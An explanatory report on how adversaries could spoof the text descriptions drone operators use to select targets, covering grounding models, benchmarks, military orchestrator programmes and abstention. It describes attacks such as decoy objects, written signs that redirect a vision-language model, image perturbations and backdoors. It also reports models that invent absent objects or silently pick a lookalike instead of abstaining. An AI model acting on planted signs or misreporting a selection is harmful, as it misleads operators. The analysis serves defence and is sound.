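# Spoofing the descriptions that operators use to select targets for drones

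## How a drone turns a description into a selected object

Drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles, carry cameras for search and rescue, traffic monitoring, industrial inspection and other jobs that require finding one particular object and keeping it in view. A conventional tracker starts from a box that someone has drawn around the object, and a conventional detector finds only the classes it was trained on, such as "car" or "person". Newer systems let the operator type or speak a description instead. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text or coordinates, then helps find the object that matches.

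Researchers call an operator's description of a target a referring expression, meaning a phrase intended to pick out one object or group. The intended target is the object the operator has in mind, and the selected object is the one the system picks. Spoofing is deliberate interference that makes the selected object differ from the intended target while the system keeps running as if nothing were wrong. An adversary can attempt it through the words, the scene, the image or the model. Which of these are possible depends on how the system uses a phrase to select an object.

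### One command and three vans

Suppose a drone hovers over a builders' yard with three white vans in view, and the operator tells it to follow "the white van with a ladder, next to the blue truck".

| | White van | Has a ladder | Next to the blue truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van A | yes | yes | yes |
| Van B | yes | yes | no |
| Van C | yes | no | yes |

Van A is the intended target. Vans B and C are distractors (other objects of the same kind), and they are hard ones because each fits part of the description. A system must account for the truck to tell A from B, and for the ladder to tell A from C.

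If the operator speaks the description, software first transcribes it, and in a simple pipeline every later step uses only the transcript. If the software transcribes "van" as "man", the drone searches for people.

The system then parses the instruction. "Follow" is the action and goes to the flight software. The rest is the referring expression, which goes to a grounding model, a model that locates the described object in an image. The expression gives a kind of object (van), attributes (white, with a ladder) and a relation to something else (next to the blue truck). Some grounding models handle such parts separately. *Referring Expression Comprehension* (Qiao, Deng and Wu, 2020), a survey of the field, describes a network called MAttNet that has separate modules for an object's appearance, its location and its relations to other objects. Each module scores the candidates, and the network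 combines the scores. In a design like that, van B scores badly on relations and van C scores badly on appearance, but both still get most of the available score, so van A's lead over either one may depend on a single module.

### From description to tracking in CloudTrack

*CloudTrack* (Blei, Krawez and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete system of this kind, built to find missing people from the air. It takes typed text and has no speech stage. Typical descriptions are an injured man in a grey shirt or a red SUV parked in the forest. Other researchers later attacked the system by placing written words in the camera's view.

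The drone sends a camera image over a network link to a server, where a detector called Grounding DINO proposes objects. Grounding DINO is an open-vocabulary detector, which means it looks for whatever a text prompt names and has no fixed list of classes. It detects small objects well, but Blei and colleagues found that it handles detailed descriptions poorly. When given the full phrase about the injured man, it drew boxes around everybody in the picture. So they prompt it with a broader class, such as "person". In the builders' yard the prompt would be "van", and the detector would return all three vans as candidates.

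The server then cuts each candidate out of the image, with a 50-pixel margin around the box for context, and passes the cut-out and the full description to a vision-language model. This model, the verifier, provides a second check on whether the candidate fits. Vision-language models handle meaning better than the detector does, but they gave random answers and hallucinated when dealing with small objects in a large image. Using cut-outs means the model doesn't have to search the whole image for the object.

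When the verifier confirms a candidate, the server sends the coordinates of its box to the drone. A lightweight tracker on board then follows whatever is in the box from frame to frame until a person has reviewed the find. The best of the six trackers that Blei and colleagues tried ran at 66 frames per second on one common drone computer and at 29 on a Raspberry Pi 4. The tracker works from the box, not the description, so if the box starts around the wrong van, a good tracker will keep the drone on that van.

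Trackers also lose objects. When the tracker's confidence score drops below a threshold, CloudTrack restarts it from a new detection. If there are several detections, it picks the one closest to the last known box, measured by adding the differences in horizontal position, vertical position, width and height, in pixels. A candidate 12 pixels to the right, 3 pixels lower, 2 pixels narrower and 1 pixel shorter has a total of 18. The total doesn't include how well a candidate matches the description, so if van C wrongly passes the check while parked beside van A, CloudTrack can select it based on its position and size alone.

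Blei and colleagues tested how much the verifier helps, using eight descriptions on 1,981 drone images of actors posing as people in need of rescue. They measured average precision, a score that rises when a system finds the right people and falls when it makes false finds. With GPT4-mini (their name for the OpenAI model they used) as verifier, CloudTrack averaged 49.4%, against 30.2% for Grounding DINO alone. The gain varied widely between descriptions. The score rose from 16.5% to 54.8% for a person in a blue shirt, but only from 37.1% to 38.1% for a person who might be injured. It barely changed for "any person", as one would expect.

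The verifier slows processing because it runs once for every candidate, taking about 2.2 seconds each time. Images took about 7 seconds each on average, compared with 0.3 seconds for the detector alone. At that rate per candidate, a car park with thirty vans would take over a minute.

The instructions to GPT4-mini tell it to answer yes when in doubt, which suits a search for missing people but would suit the yard less well. In a rescue, a supervisor can dismiss a false alarm at a glance, while a person who is missed may die. The model accordingly recommended help for an uninjured child who was standing alone. In the yard, the same instruction would make it more likely to accept vans B and C.

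The other choice is the cut-out, which may leave out nearby objects that the description mentions. The box around a person always includes the grey shirt they are wearing, but the box around a van doesn't include the blue truck next to it, and whether any of the truck falls within a 50-pixel margin depends on how large the vehicles appear. Van A and van B could therefore produce nearly the same cut-out, showing a white van, a ladder and some tarmac. The eight test descriptions all cover things visible in a picture of one person (clothing, posture, signs of injury), so the scores don't measure how the verifier would handle "next to the blue truck".

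### What counts as a correct box

Stripped of its engineering, the grounding step is a function. It takes an image *I* and an expression *T* and returns a box *b*:

*f*(*I*, *T*) = *b*

*GrabVG* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2026) defines this function for drone images. It takes an image *I*, which is a grid of pixels with three colour values each, and an expression *T*, which is a sequence of words. It returns *b*, four numbers between 0 and 1 that fix a rectangle in the image. The model lists candidate boxes, scores each on how well it matches the expression, and returns the box with the highest score, however low that score is. The function therefore still returns a box if van A drives off.

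*UniRef-UAV* (Tian, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, in which the output is a set of one box, many boxes or none. The correct output for "the white vans" can therefore be several boxes, and the correct output for a no-target expression, which matches nothing in view, is an empty set.

To decide whether a returned box is right, researchers compare it with a box that a human annotator has drawn or approved. The measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

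IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes, and by convention a box counts as correct at 0.5 or above. Suppose the true box around van A is 40 pixels long and 20 high, and the model returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. Each box has an area of 800, the overlap is 30 × 20 = 600, and the union is 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the box counts as correct. If the drone climbs until the van appears half as long and half as high, the same 10-pixel error leaves an overlap of 100 and a union of 300. The IoU is then 0.33, and the box counts as incorrect.

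So the threshold is harsher on small objects. It also rejects both a loose box around van A and a tight box around van C. A benchmark score does not distinguish these two errors, though only the second would send the drone after the wrong van.

### Why the view from above is harder

Most research on referring expressions has used ordinary photographs, taken at head height and showing a few large objects. In gRefCOCO, a standard collection of such photographs, an annotated object fills about 10% of the image on average, compared with 1.3% in the drone images that Tian and colleagues gathered. The drone images also contain many more lookalikes. Wang and colleagues add that the high viewpoint weakens perspective and depth and lays objects out in repetitive patterns. In a full lorry park, several white vans may each have a truck beside them, so "the white van beside the truck" does little to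 identify the intended one.

The same landmark can also look drastically different from one moment to the next as a drone changes height, pitch and heading, whereas a ground robot's camera stays at much the same level (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots*). For example, a drone directly above a van can't see the lettering on its side, and it may lose sight of a ladder on the roof when it is no longer overhead.

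*RefDrone* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around these problems. Its 17,900 expressions refer to 63,679 object instances in 8,536 drone images. Only about a third of the expressions refer to exactly one object, while 11,362 refer to several (242 in one case) and 847 refer to nothing in the image. Small objects, defined as those with an area under 32 × 32 pixels, make up 31% of the total. On a van 30 pixels long, a roof ladder is a stripe two or three pixels wide, and large multimodal models often shrink the image before they process it.

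Sun and colleagues score models in two ways, both with the 0.5 threshold. The per-object figures count each box separately. F1 combines the share of returned boxes that are right with the share of true objects that the model found. The stricter measure, whole-answer accuracy, counts an answer as correct only if every box is right, or if the model returns no box when there is nothing to find.

| Model | Setting | F1 per object | Accuracy per object | Whole-answer accuracy |
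|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (larger version) | as released | 2.0% | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| CogVLM | as released | 15.4% | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Grounding DINO (larger version) | trained on RefDrone | 32.0% | 20.0% | 22.3% |
| NGDINO (larger version) | trained on RefDrone | 34.4% | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| RDAgent | trained detector plus GPT-4o | 58.1% | 41.1% | 23.5% |

CogVLM was the best of the models that Sun and colleagues tested without further training. NGDINO, their own model, extends Grounding DINO with a part that estimates how many objects the expression refers to. RDAgent divides the work roughly as CloudTrack does, with a detector that proposes objects and a large multimodal model that selects the ones the words refer to. RDAgent is far ahead when scored per object, but no better than NGDINO when scored on whole answers. Even the best systems made at least one error in more than three-quarters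 of their answers.

The first row also shows why Blei and colleagues were wise to prompt Grounding DINO only with "person" in CloudTrack. The model as released is close to useless when given full expressions about drone scenes.

Accuracy is lower on small objects. RDAgent scored 33% on small objects and 47% on large ones, while the smaller version of NGDINO scored 11% and 40%. Qwen-VL, a general vision-language model, scored under 1% on small objects even after training on the benchmark.

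These numbers need some discounting. RDAgent was originally the tool that wrote the expressions, using GPT-4o, and human annotators checked the results. It was therefore tested on expressions it had helped write, which may have raised its score. Some labels were also inaccurate, and *Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses part of RefDrone, corrected boxes and expressions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the table shows what was hard about aerial scenes for that generation, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

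Scores are much higher when every expression fits exactly one object. Wang and colleagues report that their model returned a correct box for 67.3% of expressions on AerialVG and 80.3% on AerialSense, both single-target aerial benchmarks. *Towards Accurate UAV Image Perception* (2025) explains that the AerialSense annotators wrote each description so that category, appearance and position together identify one object. This makes AerialSense an easier test than RefDrone, and probably easier than descriptions written by an operator in a hurry. Even without an adversary, the model failed to return a correct box for about one in five AerialSense descriptions.

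Detectors trained on ground-level photographs do poorly on drone images. Tian and colleagues trained one detector on different collections and tested it on their own drone images, counting an answer as correct only if it contained exactly the right set of boxes. The detector succeeded on 11.6% of queries after training on gRefCOCO, a collection of ground-level photographs, and on 46.6% after training on their drone collection. A third version, trained on aerial images in which every expression has exactly one target, succeeded on only 2.2%, so a model has to learn that the number of targets varies as well as learning the aerial viewpoint. Much of the evidence on spoofing comes from ordinary photographs, so its percentages may be too high or too low for drones.

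### Where language control of drones stands

CloudTrack is a research system, but the US military is trying to put plain-language control of unmanned vehicles into service. On 13 January 2026 it opened a competition for the software, with up to $100 million in prizes. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, asked in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) for an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine instructions. Companies compete in increasingly difficult sprints and drop out if they fail one.

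The sample commands in the guidance to industry mostly concern movement. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes two of them. One puts craft 1 to 5 into a formation, and the other has them hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a named line. The article rates voice control as probably the hardest part of the project. It also quotes a warning that the orchestrator may eventually have to run without access to the cloud. That requirement would rule out a design like CloudTrack's, which runs its verifier on a distant server.

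OpenAI's role in the competition is reportedly narrow. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two of them said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would have no role in operating the swarm, weapons integration or targeting authority. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's involvement cursory and said two partners had put its open-source model into their bids. SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working on the whole project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

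Translating a command and choosing a target are different operations. "Move 50 metres east" needs no camera, and the language work is over once software has turned it into an action, a distance and a direction. "Follow the white van with a ladder, next to the blue truck" translates just as easily into an action and an object, but the object is still a string of words, which another component or a person has to match to something in the image. The drone can therefore follow the wrong van even when the translation is flawless. The translating model also writes the phrase that the grounding model receives, so if it shortens that phrase to "white van with ladder", it affects the choice of target despite having no authority over targeting.

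The later stages of the competition include "target-related awareness and sharing", according to the Pentagon's description, quoted by Bloomberg. Who or what chooses the targets at that point is not public. The contractor Auterion told Breaking Defense that in a related military test in January 2026, a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software.

The competition was still running on 19 November 2026, when the department announced that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results on completion, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The programme is meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators have tested each entry live and assessed whether it lightens the operator's workload.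 Public sources do not show whether any entry selects objects from descriptions or, if so, how it grounds a description in a camera image.

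## What counts as spoofing a description

A drone that follows the wrong van may have a poor grounding model, an operator who described the van badly, or an adversary working against it. The earlier definition of spoofing sets three conditions:

- An adversary acts, and the act is what changes the selection.
- The selected object is not the intended target.
- The system proceeds as normal, which means it doesn't stop, abstain (refuse to select) or warn the operator.

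Other fields use the word more broadly or more narrowly. In the computer security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one definition of *spoofing* is "the deliberate inducement of a user or resource to take incorrect action", which covers most attacks on drones. MITRE's *Spoofing*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, is narrower. The adversary forges inputs such as sensor measurements or navigation signals, and onboard logic acts on them with the flight code unchanged. The spoofed system proceeds as normal because forged inputs that pass basic checks look like any others. But spoofing a description needn't involve forged inputs. If an adversary parks a real white van with a real ladder beside the blue truck, the camera still shows the yard accurately.

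### Failures that resemble spoofing

The drone can go after the wrong van with no adversary involved. The speech software may get a word wrong, the grounding model may fail to detect the truck, or a tradesman may happen to park a van that fits the description. Safeguards against such mistakes will often help against spoofing too. But the error rates for accidents don't predict how often spoofing will succeed, because an adversary looks for the cases that a model handles worst.

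Errors that occur without an attack also complicate measurement. Suppose a model picks the wrong van in 20 out of 100 trials without an attack and in 65 out of 100 under attack. Reporting a 65% attack success rate (the share of trials in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted) would credit the adversary with mistakes the model makes anyway. The increase of 45 percentage points better measures the attack's effect.

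Jamming drowns out a signal, such as the video feed or the radio link. A drone that detects the loss will typically hover or fly home instead of proceeding as normal. Someone who steals the control link sends the drone their own commands, so the operator's description plays no part. Tampering with the box coordinates that CloudTrack's server returns to the drone is similar, because the grounding model has already applied the description correctly.

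Jailbreaking means persuading a model to break its rules, for instance by producing content its developer trained it to refuse. Following the wrong white van breaks no such rule, because following a white van is a permitted task. The literature uses the term loosely. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which attacked CloudTrack with written signs, contrasts its work with jailbreaks aimed at harmful content but also calls its attack a "cross-modal jailbreak".

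The same technique can be used for sabotage or spoofing. In the opening example from Burbano and colleagues, a police officer asks a drone to find a getaway car, and someone holds up a sign with different instructions. If the drone gives up the search, reboots and falls to the ground, that is sabotage. They add that a sign could also direct the drone to follow a different car, which would be spoofing as long as the system reported no problem.

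A spoofing attempt fails if it triggers a warning that reaches the operator. *α³-SecBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tested 23 language models as drone controllers under simulated attack. Many of the models reliably noticed that something was odd and promptly raised an alert, but what they did next to stay safe was inconsistent. If an alert only ends up in a log file while the drone keeps following the wrong van, the operator is no better off, and it makes sense to count the attack as spoofing.

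### What the adversary changes, knows and wants

With the camera written in, the grounding function becomes

*b* = *f*(*c*(*S*), *T*)

where *S* is the scene, *c* is the camera and whatever carries its picture to the model, *T* is the expression, and *f* is the model. An adversary who wants a different box *b* has to change at least one of these, which gives four classes of attack.

| The adversary changes | Example in the builders' yard | Most useful knowledge |
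|---|---|---|
| The words, *T* | The phrase loses "with a ladder" before it reaches the model | Which objects are in view |
| The scene, *S* | Another van with a ladder parks by the truck, or a sign appears in view | The description, or a good guess at it |
| The image, *c*(*S*) | Altered pixels reach the model while the yard stays the same | The model, or one that behaves like it |
| The model, *f* | Training plants a hidden response to some trigger (a backdoor) | How the developer trains or obtains the model |

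Ferrag and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the drone system they target. They list 175 types of threat across seven layers: sensors, perception, planning, control, network, edge and cloud computing, and the language-model agent itself. Spoofed descriptions don't have their own layer. A changed scene comes in through perception, a changed phrase comes in through the network or the agent, and a poisoned model on CloudTrack's server would belong to the cloud. This scheme helps an engineer who has to protect each component, but it's easier to see which attacks a better model would stop if they are sorted by what the adversary changes.

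Adversaries also differ in how much they know about the description, the camera view and the model. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the task and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. This attacker can send the model test queries but doesn't know its weights, its training data or the exact image that the camera will take. Burbano and colleagues argue that the task and the system prompt often appear in product documentation or leak. An operator's description is harder to obtain because the operator composes it on the spot. But a driver who knows that a drone is looking for their van can guess that the description starts with "white van", and can base a decoy on that guess without knowing anything about the model.

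Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the adversary's aim. Someone who only wants to avoid being selected succeeds if the drone selects any wrong object, whereas someone who wants to lead the drone to a particular place needs it to select a particular one. Suppose an attack makes the model pick at random among *n* lookalikes, one of which is the operator's intended target. The chance that it picks a wrong object is 1 − 1/*n*, and the chance that it picks the specific wrong object the adversary wants is 1/*n*. These chances are 67% and 33% with three vans, and 97% and 3% with thirty. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which aim it measures.

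In the forensic lexicon that contains NIST's *Spoofing* entry, an imposter in face recognition tries either to pass as another person or to avoid being recognised as someone already on file. A decoy is like the first kind of imposter, and an intended target that its owner has altered is like the second.

### What the operator means and what the words fit

The definition of spoofing assumes an intended target, but whether there is one isn't always straightforward. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, a classic paper in the philosophy of language, Donnellan (1966) explains why by distinguishing two uses of phrases such as "the book on the table". In the referential use, the speaker has a particular thing in mind and uses the description to help the listener pick it out. In the attributive use, the speaker means whatever fits the description.

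One of his examples is the order "Bring me the book on the table". If the speaker uses the description referentially, the order can succeed even if the book is lying beside the table, because the listener can bring it and ask whether it is the one the speaker meant. But suppose the speaker has just heard that somebody put a book on their prize antique table, where nothing should be. Then only a book that has been on the table will do, and if there isn't one, nobody can carry out the order.

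An operator who is watching van A and types a description to point the drone at it is using the description referentially. Another operator may type the same words to check any white van with a ladder that has parked next to the blue truck, because that spot is a fire lane. This operator is using the description attributively. Donnellan held that the difference lies in what the speaker intends in the particular case, and that the sentence has the same grammar and, as far as he could see, the same meaning either way. He admitted that he had no argument for this, only intuitions. If he was right, no one can tell from the phrase alone which way the operator is using it.

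Computer scientists took an early interest in the distinction. Kronfeld's *Donnellan’s Distinction As An Adequacy Test For A Referring Model* (1988) analysed the cognitive structures behind the two uses as a first step towards modelling how speakers refer to things.

In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), the philosopher Saul Kripke offered another way to describe Donnellan's cases. He separates the semantic referent, which is the object that the words pick out under the conventions of the language, from the speaker's referent, which is the object that the speaker wants to talk about and believes to be the semantic referent. For example, two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and agree that Jones is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" still refers to Jones, but they are talking about Smith. *Kripke on Donnellan*, a set of university lecture notes, traces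 the idea to Paul Grice's distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. For instance, someone who says that the police are around the corner may mean that it is time to leave.

Kripke thought that the general distinction between speaker's reference and semantic reference could account for Donnellan's examples without giving "the" two meanings. The disagreement hardly matters for drones, since on either view an operator can mean one van while the words fit another. In Kripke's terms, when an operator describes van A while watching it, van A is the speaker's referent. A perfect grounding model returns the semantic referent, which is the van the words fit. An adversary can change the scene so that these are different vans.

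Leth (2020), in *Speaker’s Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, argues that human listeners are always concerned with the speaker's referent, the thing the speaker means. Benchmarks train grounding models to interpret descriptions differently. In AerialSense, for example, the object the annotators meant was by design the one their words fitted, so a score on that benchmark can't show what a model would do when the two differ.

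### Three cases in the yard

Suppose an adversary parks van D, also white and also with a ladder, on the other side of the blue truck. For an operator watching van A, following D is a mistake even though D fits the description too. On Bertrand Russell's account, which Donnellan quotes, a description denotes something only if exactly one thing fits it, so the words alone now denote nothing. If the truck then moves so that only D is next to it, the words denote D, but the operator still means A.

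For the operator checking the fire lane, D is as good an answer as A. The adversary may have wasted that operator's time but hasn't caused a wrong selection, so the same van in the same place can spoof one operator and not the other. Many real requests fall between these two cases. If a neighbour phones to complain about a white van with a ladder by the truck, the operator wants the van the neighbour saw, even though the operator hasn't seen it, so a van that arrived after the call is the wrong one.

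In another case, the adversary is the driver of van A, who takes the ladder off before the drone has selected anything. The operator watching A still means A. In a similar example from Donnellan, someone at a party asks who the man drinking a martini is, and the man turns out to have water in his glass. The question is still about him, and someone can still answer it. A grounding model can't identify A as easily, because A is now a white van next to the truck with no ladder, just like C, while B has a ladder but isn't next to the truck. Each van meets two of the three parts of the description. A model that always returns its best-scoring box will return one of them, and if it returns B or C, the driver has spoofed it. If it returns nothing, the driver has hidden the van, which may be all they wanted, but hasn't spoofed the model. For the fire-lane operator, no van fits the description any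 longer, so an empty answer is correct.

Sometimes the operator's description is wrong from the start. Suppose the operator wants the drone to follow van C, mistakes a bundle of pipes on its roof for a ladder, and types the usual description. The drone follows van A instead. As Donnellan notes, a misdescription will normally mislead the audience. The operator's error is an honest mistake if no adversary caused it, but it is spoofing if somebody arranged the pipes to look like a ladder, or phoned in a false report, to mislead the operator. A better grounding model would not help against this kind of spoofing, because the adversary deceives the operator before the model receives any input.

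A description can be badly wrong and still have an intended target. Donnellan imagines a speaker asking about a distant "man carrying a walking stick." If the stick is really an umbrella, the speaker has still referred to the man, and if the "man" is really a rock, the speaker has referred to the rock. Reference may fail only when nothing is there but a trick of the light. An operator looking at a few blurred pixels could make any of these mistakes. If the "van" was a patch of glare, there is no intended target, and any object the drone selects will be wrong.

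### Whether an accurate model would be enough

It is tempting to treat spoofing as a problem that better models will solve. An argument against that view runs as follows:

1. A grounding model selects the object that fits the description.
2. An adversary can change which object fits.
3. The model has only the description and the scene to go on.
4. So a model that makes no errors can still select the wrong object.

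"No errors" here means that the model always returns what the words fit, which benchmarks score as correct. If any departure from the operator's meaning counted as an error, the conclusion would be false by definition, but nobody could build an error-free model from an image and a phrase alone. For example, once only van D in the yard fits the description, one operator may still mean A while another means whatever fits. The image *c*(*S*) and the expression *T* are the same for both operators, so *f* returns the same box to both, and that box is wrong for one of them.

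Current models don't reliably select the object that fits a description, and they sometimes accept one that matches only part of it. This doesn't affect the argument, which assumes a perfectly accurate model. A more serious problem is that even a perfect model doesn't have to choose when several objects fit. Given both A and D, it could return both boxes or abstain. To fool such a model by changing the scene, an adversary has to make the decoy fit the description and the intended target stop fitting it.

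How easily an adversary can spoof a description depends on the description and on what they control. Removing a ladder or moving a truck is quicker than respraying a vehicle. The owner of the intended target can change most of what a camera sees of it, but a stranger may be able to do little more than park something nearby. Descriptions of past events, such as "the van that came in through the north gate", are harder to spoof because nobody can change what has already happened, but a model needs some record of the past to use them.

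The argument also covers only some attacks. A sign doesn't turn one van into another, and neither does a perturbation, which is a computed change to the image that is often too small to notice. Signs, perturbations and backdoors all work by making the model err, so a model that never erred would be immune to them. Lettering is an exception if the description mentions it, since "the van marked Miller" fits any van on which someone has painted "Miller". A perfect model would still be vulnerable to a changed phrase, a real change in the scene, or an adversary who replaces the whole image with a picture of a different yard.

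The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the model has only the description and the scene. This holds for the function *f* and for benchmarks that score one image at a time, but a drone films continuously, and earlier frames can tie the description to a particular van. If the system selects van A and the ladder comes off five minutes later, a tracker that works from the box can stay on A. The missing ladder matters only if the tracker loses the van and the system has to find it again. CloudTrack then restarts from the nearest candidate, which uses a little history, but it would be just as likely to keep the drone on D if the system had selected D first.

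Other evidence could help in the same way. Coordinates would distinguish A from D if the vans were further apart than the error in the reported position. Knowledge of the mission would help with the neighbour's complaint. If the call came at 9:40 and D arrived at 9:55, D can't be the van the neighbour saw.

Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, uses "public referent" for whatever the publicly available cues at the time of speaking suggest the speaker means. For a drone, the cues might include where the camera was pointing, what the operator had selected before and what the job was. A system that uses them has a better chance of finding the object the operator means, though cues can mislead, and an adversary may be able to plant them.

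If *E* is this extra evidence, the system computes *f*(*c*(*S*), *T*, *E*). The two operators who typed the same words can then get different boxes if *E* differs between them, for example because one had the camera trained on A for the past minute. If *E* is the same for both, or if the adversary can change it too, the original problem returns. So a system free of errors can still select the wrong object, but only when its inputs together favour that object over the intended target. That is harder for an adversary to arrange, especially if some of the inputs come from a source they can't reach.

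An operator can add details to a description to exclude decoys, but this also makes it more likely that nothing in view will fit, not even the intended target. Suppose the target is a van, and each detail has a 95% chance of being both true of it and visible from the air, independently of the others. The van then fits all of a three-detail description 86% of the time (0.95³), and all of an eight-detail description only 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

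## Descriptions that fit several objects or none

A description can fit nothing in view, or it can fit two objects equally well. In either case, the system has to guess unless it can abstain instead of always returning one box.

### Why a forced choice is a guess

A model that always returns its highest-scoring box uses only the order of the scores. It returns the same van whether that van scores 0.95 or 0.05, and whether the second-best box scores much lower or almost the same.

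Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *VIRO*, tested three older methods, which choose from a pool of proposed regions, on descriptions that matched nothing in the picture. All three returned a box every time, a failure they call forced prediction. Qian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *UGround*, list seven recent methods that outline the described object, and three of them also cannot reject a description that fits nothing.

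Training also encourages models that could, in principle, answer "none" to draw a box anyway. If every training description has a target, a random box will occasionally overlap it and earn some credit, while "none" is always wrong. Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, say this is why models draw boxes for objects that aren't there.

In the builders' yard, once the decoy van D is parked by the blue truck, it fits the description as well as van A does. If the model must choose among *k* matches that it can't tell apart, it picks the right one with probability 1/*k*. The first decoy causes the largest drop in the operator's chance of getting the right van, from 100% to 50%. The second lowers it to 33% and the third to 25%.

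Hiding the intended target does more. If van A drives into a shed, a forced choice is wrong whatever else is in view.

The 1/*k* figure assumes that the matches score equally. In practice, one van will score slightly higher because of the light or the angle, and the model may return that van every time. An adversary who can influence which van scores higher can shift the odds away from 1/*k*.

### A minimum score and a minimum margin

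A simple remedy is to have the system select an object only if the best candidate reaches a minimum score and beats the second-best by a minimum margin. Otherwise, the system abstains. The scores below are invented, with the minimum score set at 0.60 and the minimum margin at 0.15.

| Vans in view | Best | Second-best | Forced choice | With both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, 0.90 | B, 0.55 | A | A |
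| A, B, C, D | A, 0.90 | D, 0.88 | A | Abstains, margin 0.02 |
| B only | B, 0.55 | None | B | Abstains, score too low |
| B, C, D | D, 0.88 | B, 0.55 | D | D |
| A (in deep shade), B, C | A, 0.66 | B, 0.55 | A | Abstains, margin 0.11 |

The margin detects the duplicate in the second row, where the forced choice happens to be right but a passing cloud could reverse it. The minimum score is needed when B is alone, because there is no second candidate to compare it with.

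In the fourth row, the decoy D has replaced A and passes both tests easily, so the drone follows it. Neither test can detect a substitution, because both measure how well the objects in view fit the words. The tests can also reject a correct selection, as in the last row, where shade has lowered A's score.

Stricter thresholds produce more refusals of this last kind and fewer wrong selections. A good threshold is hard to find because the same score can mean different things for different sets of images. Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, trained a detector that uses a vision-language model's internal activity to predict whether an object named in a question is missing from the image. On the image collection used to set the threshold, the detector raised false alarms on 2 of 120 images in which the object was present. With the same threshold, it raised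 false alarms on 79 of 115 such images from a second collection. A threshold chosen on ground-level photographs could be just as unreliable for pictures taken from a drone.

### How often models abstain

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, May 2026) introduces RoboAbstention, a benchmark that tests whether models decline instructions they can't properly carry out. It contains 6,069 instructions and 1,250 indoor images from five robotics collections. The images show kitchens, desks and similar scenes, and none come from a drone.

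Yeke and colleagues had a vision-language model list the objects in each image, with their colours, states and positions. They then used fixed rules to find problems, such as two red bowls that the list didn't distinguish, and templates to turn each problem into an instruction ("pick up the red bowl"). Two of the eight kinds of problem bear directly on selecting a target: a missing referent, where the object described isn't in the scene, and an ambiguous referent, where the description fits several objects. The others include contradictory instructions and requests that need a sense the robot lacks.

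Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200.

| Model | Missing referent | Ambiguous referent | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 6.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 2.4% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7% | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 0.0% | 12.9% |
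| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% |

The figures are the share of instructions on which each model abstained, and the correct share was always 100%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robots' actions, did worse than Google's general model. Across all six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% for instructions with a missing referent and 2.6% for ambiguous instructions. GPT-5.4 didn't abstain on any of the 420 ambiguous instructions.

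This makes a duplicate more attractive to an adversary than it would be against a model that noticed ambiguity. But the 2.6% probably overstates the problem slightly. Someone who asks for "the red bowl" when there are two may be happy with either, so a helpful robot might reasonably pick one up, whereas an operator following a particular van needs the drone to follow that van.

The standard instructions to the models also favoured action, because they told each model to respond with what it would do to complete the task and didn't mention that it could decline. Yeke and colleagues then tried prompts that mentioned this option on a subset of 1,000 instructions. A prompt that allowed abstention and listed the situations that call for it raised Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 18.2% to 90.8%, and adding worked examples brought it to 93.6%. GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 15.4% to 88.6% with the same combination.

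These are large gains for a change of prompt, but every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Because Yeke and colleagues did not test valid instructions, their results don't show how often the new prompts would make a robot refuse a clear request. The prompts also name the same kinds of problem that the benchmark tests, which makes the test easier than meeting an unfamiliar problem in the field.

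More reasoning made GPT-5.4 Mini less likely to abstain. It abstained on 14.2% of instructions with reasoning switched off and on 9.8% at the highest setting. When the described object was missing, the rate fell from 12.7% to 4.6%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to construct a plausible plan or a workaround.

They also had a language model sort GPT-5.4's failures by type. In the largest group, 964 cases, GPT-5.4 picked one plausible object without asking which was meant. In 702 cases, it treated an uncertain object as clearly identified. In 430, it invented an object, such as a red card that wasn't there, and described picking it up. In 287, it planned to search for the missing object and carried on as if the search would succeed. In 90, it substituted a lookalike, such as handing over a toy apple when asked for an apple.

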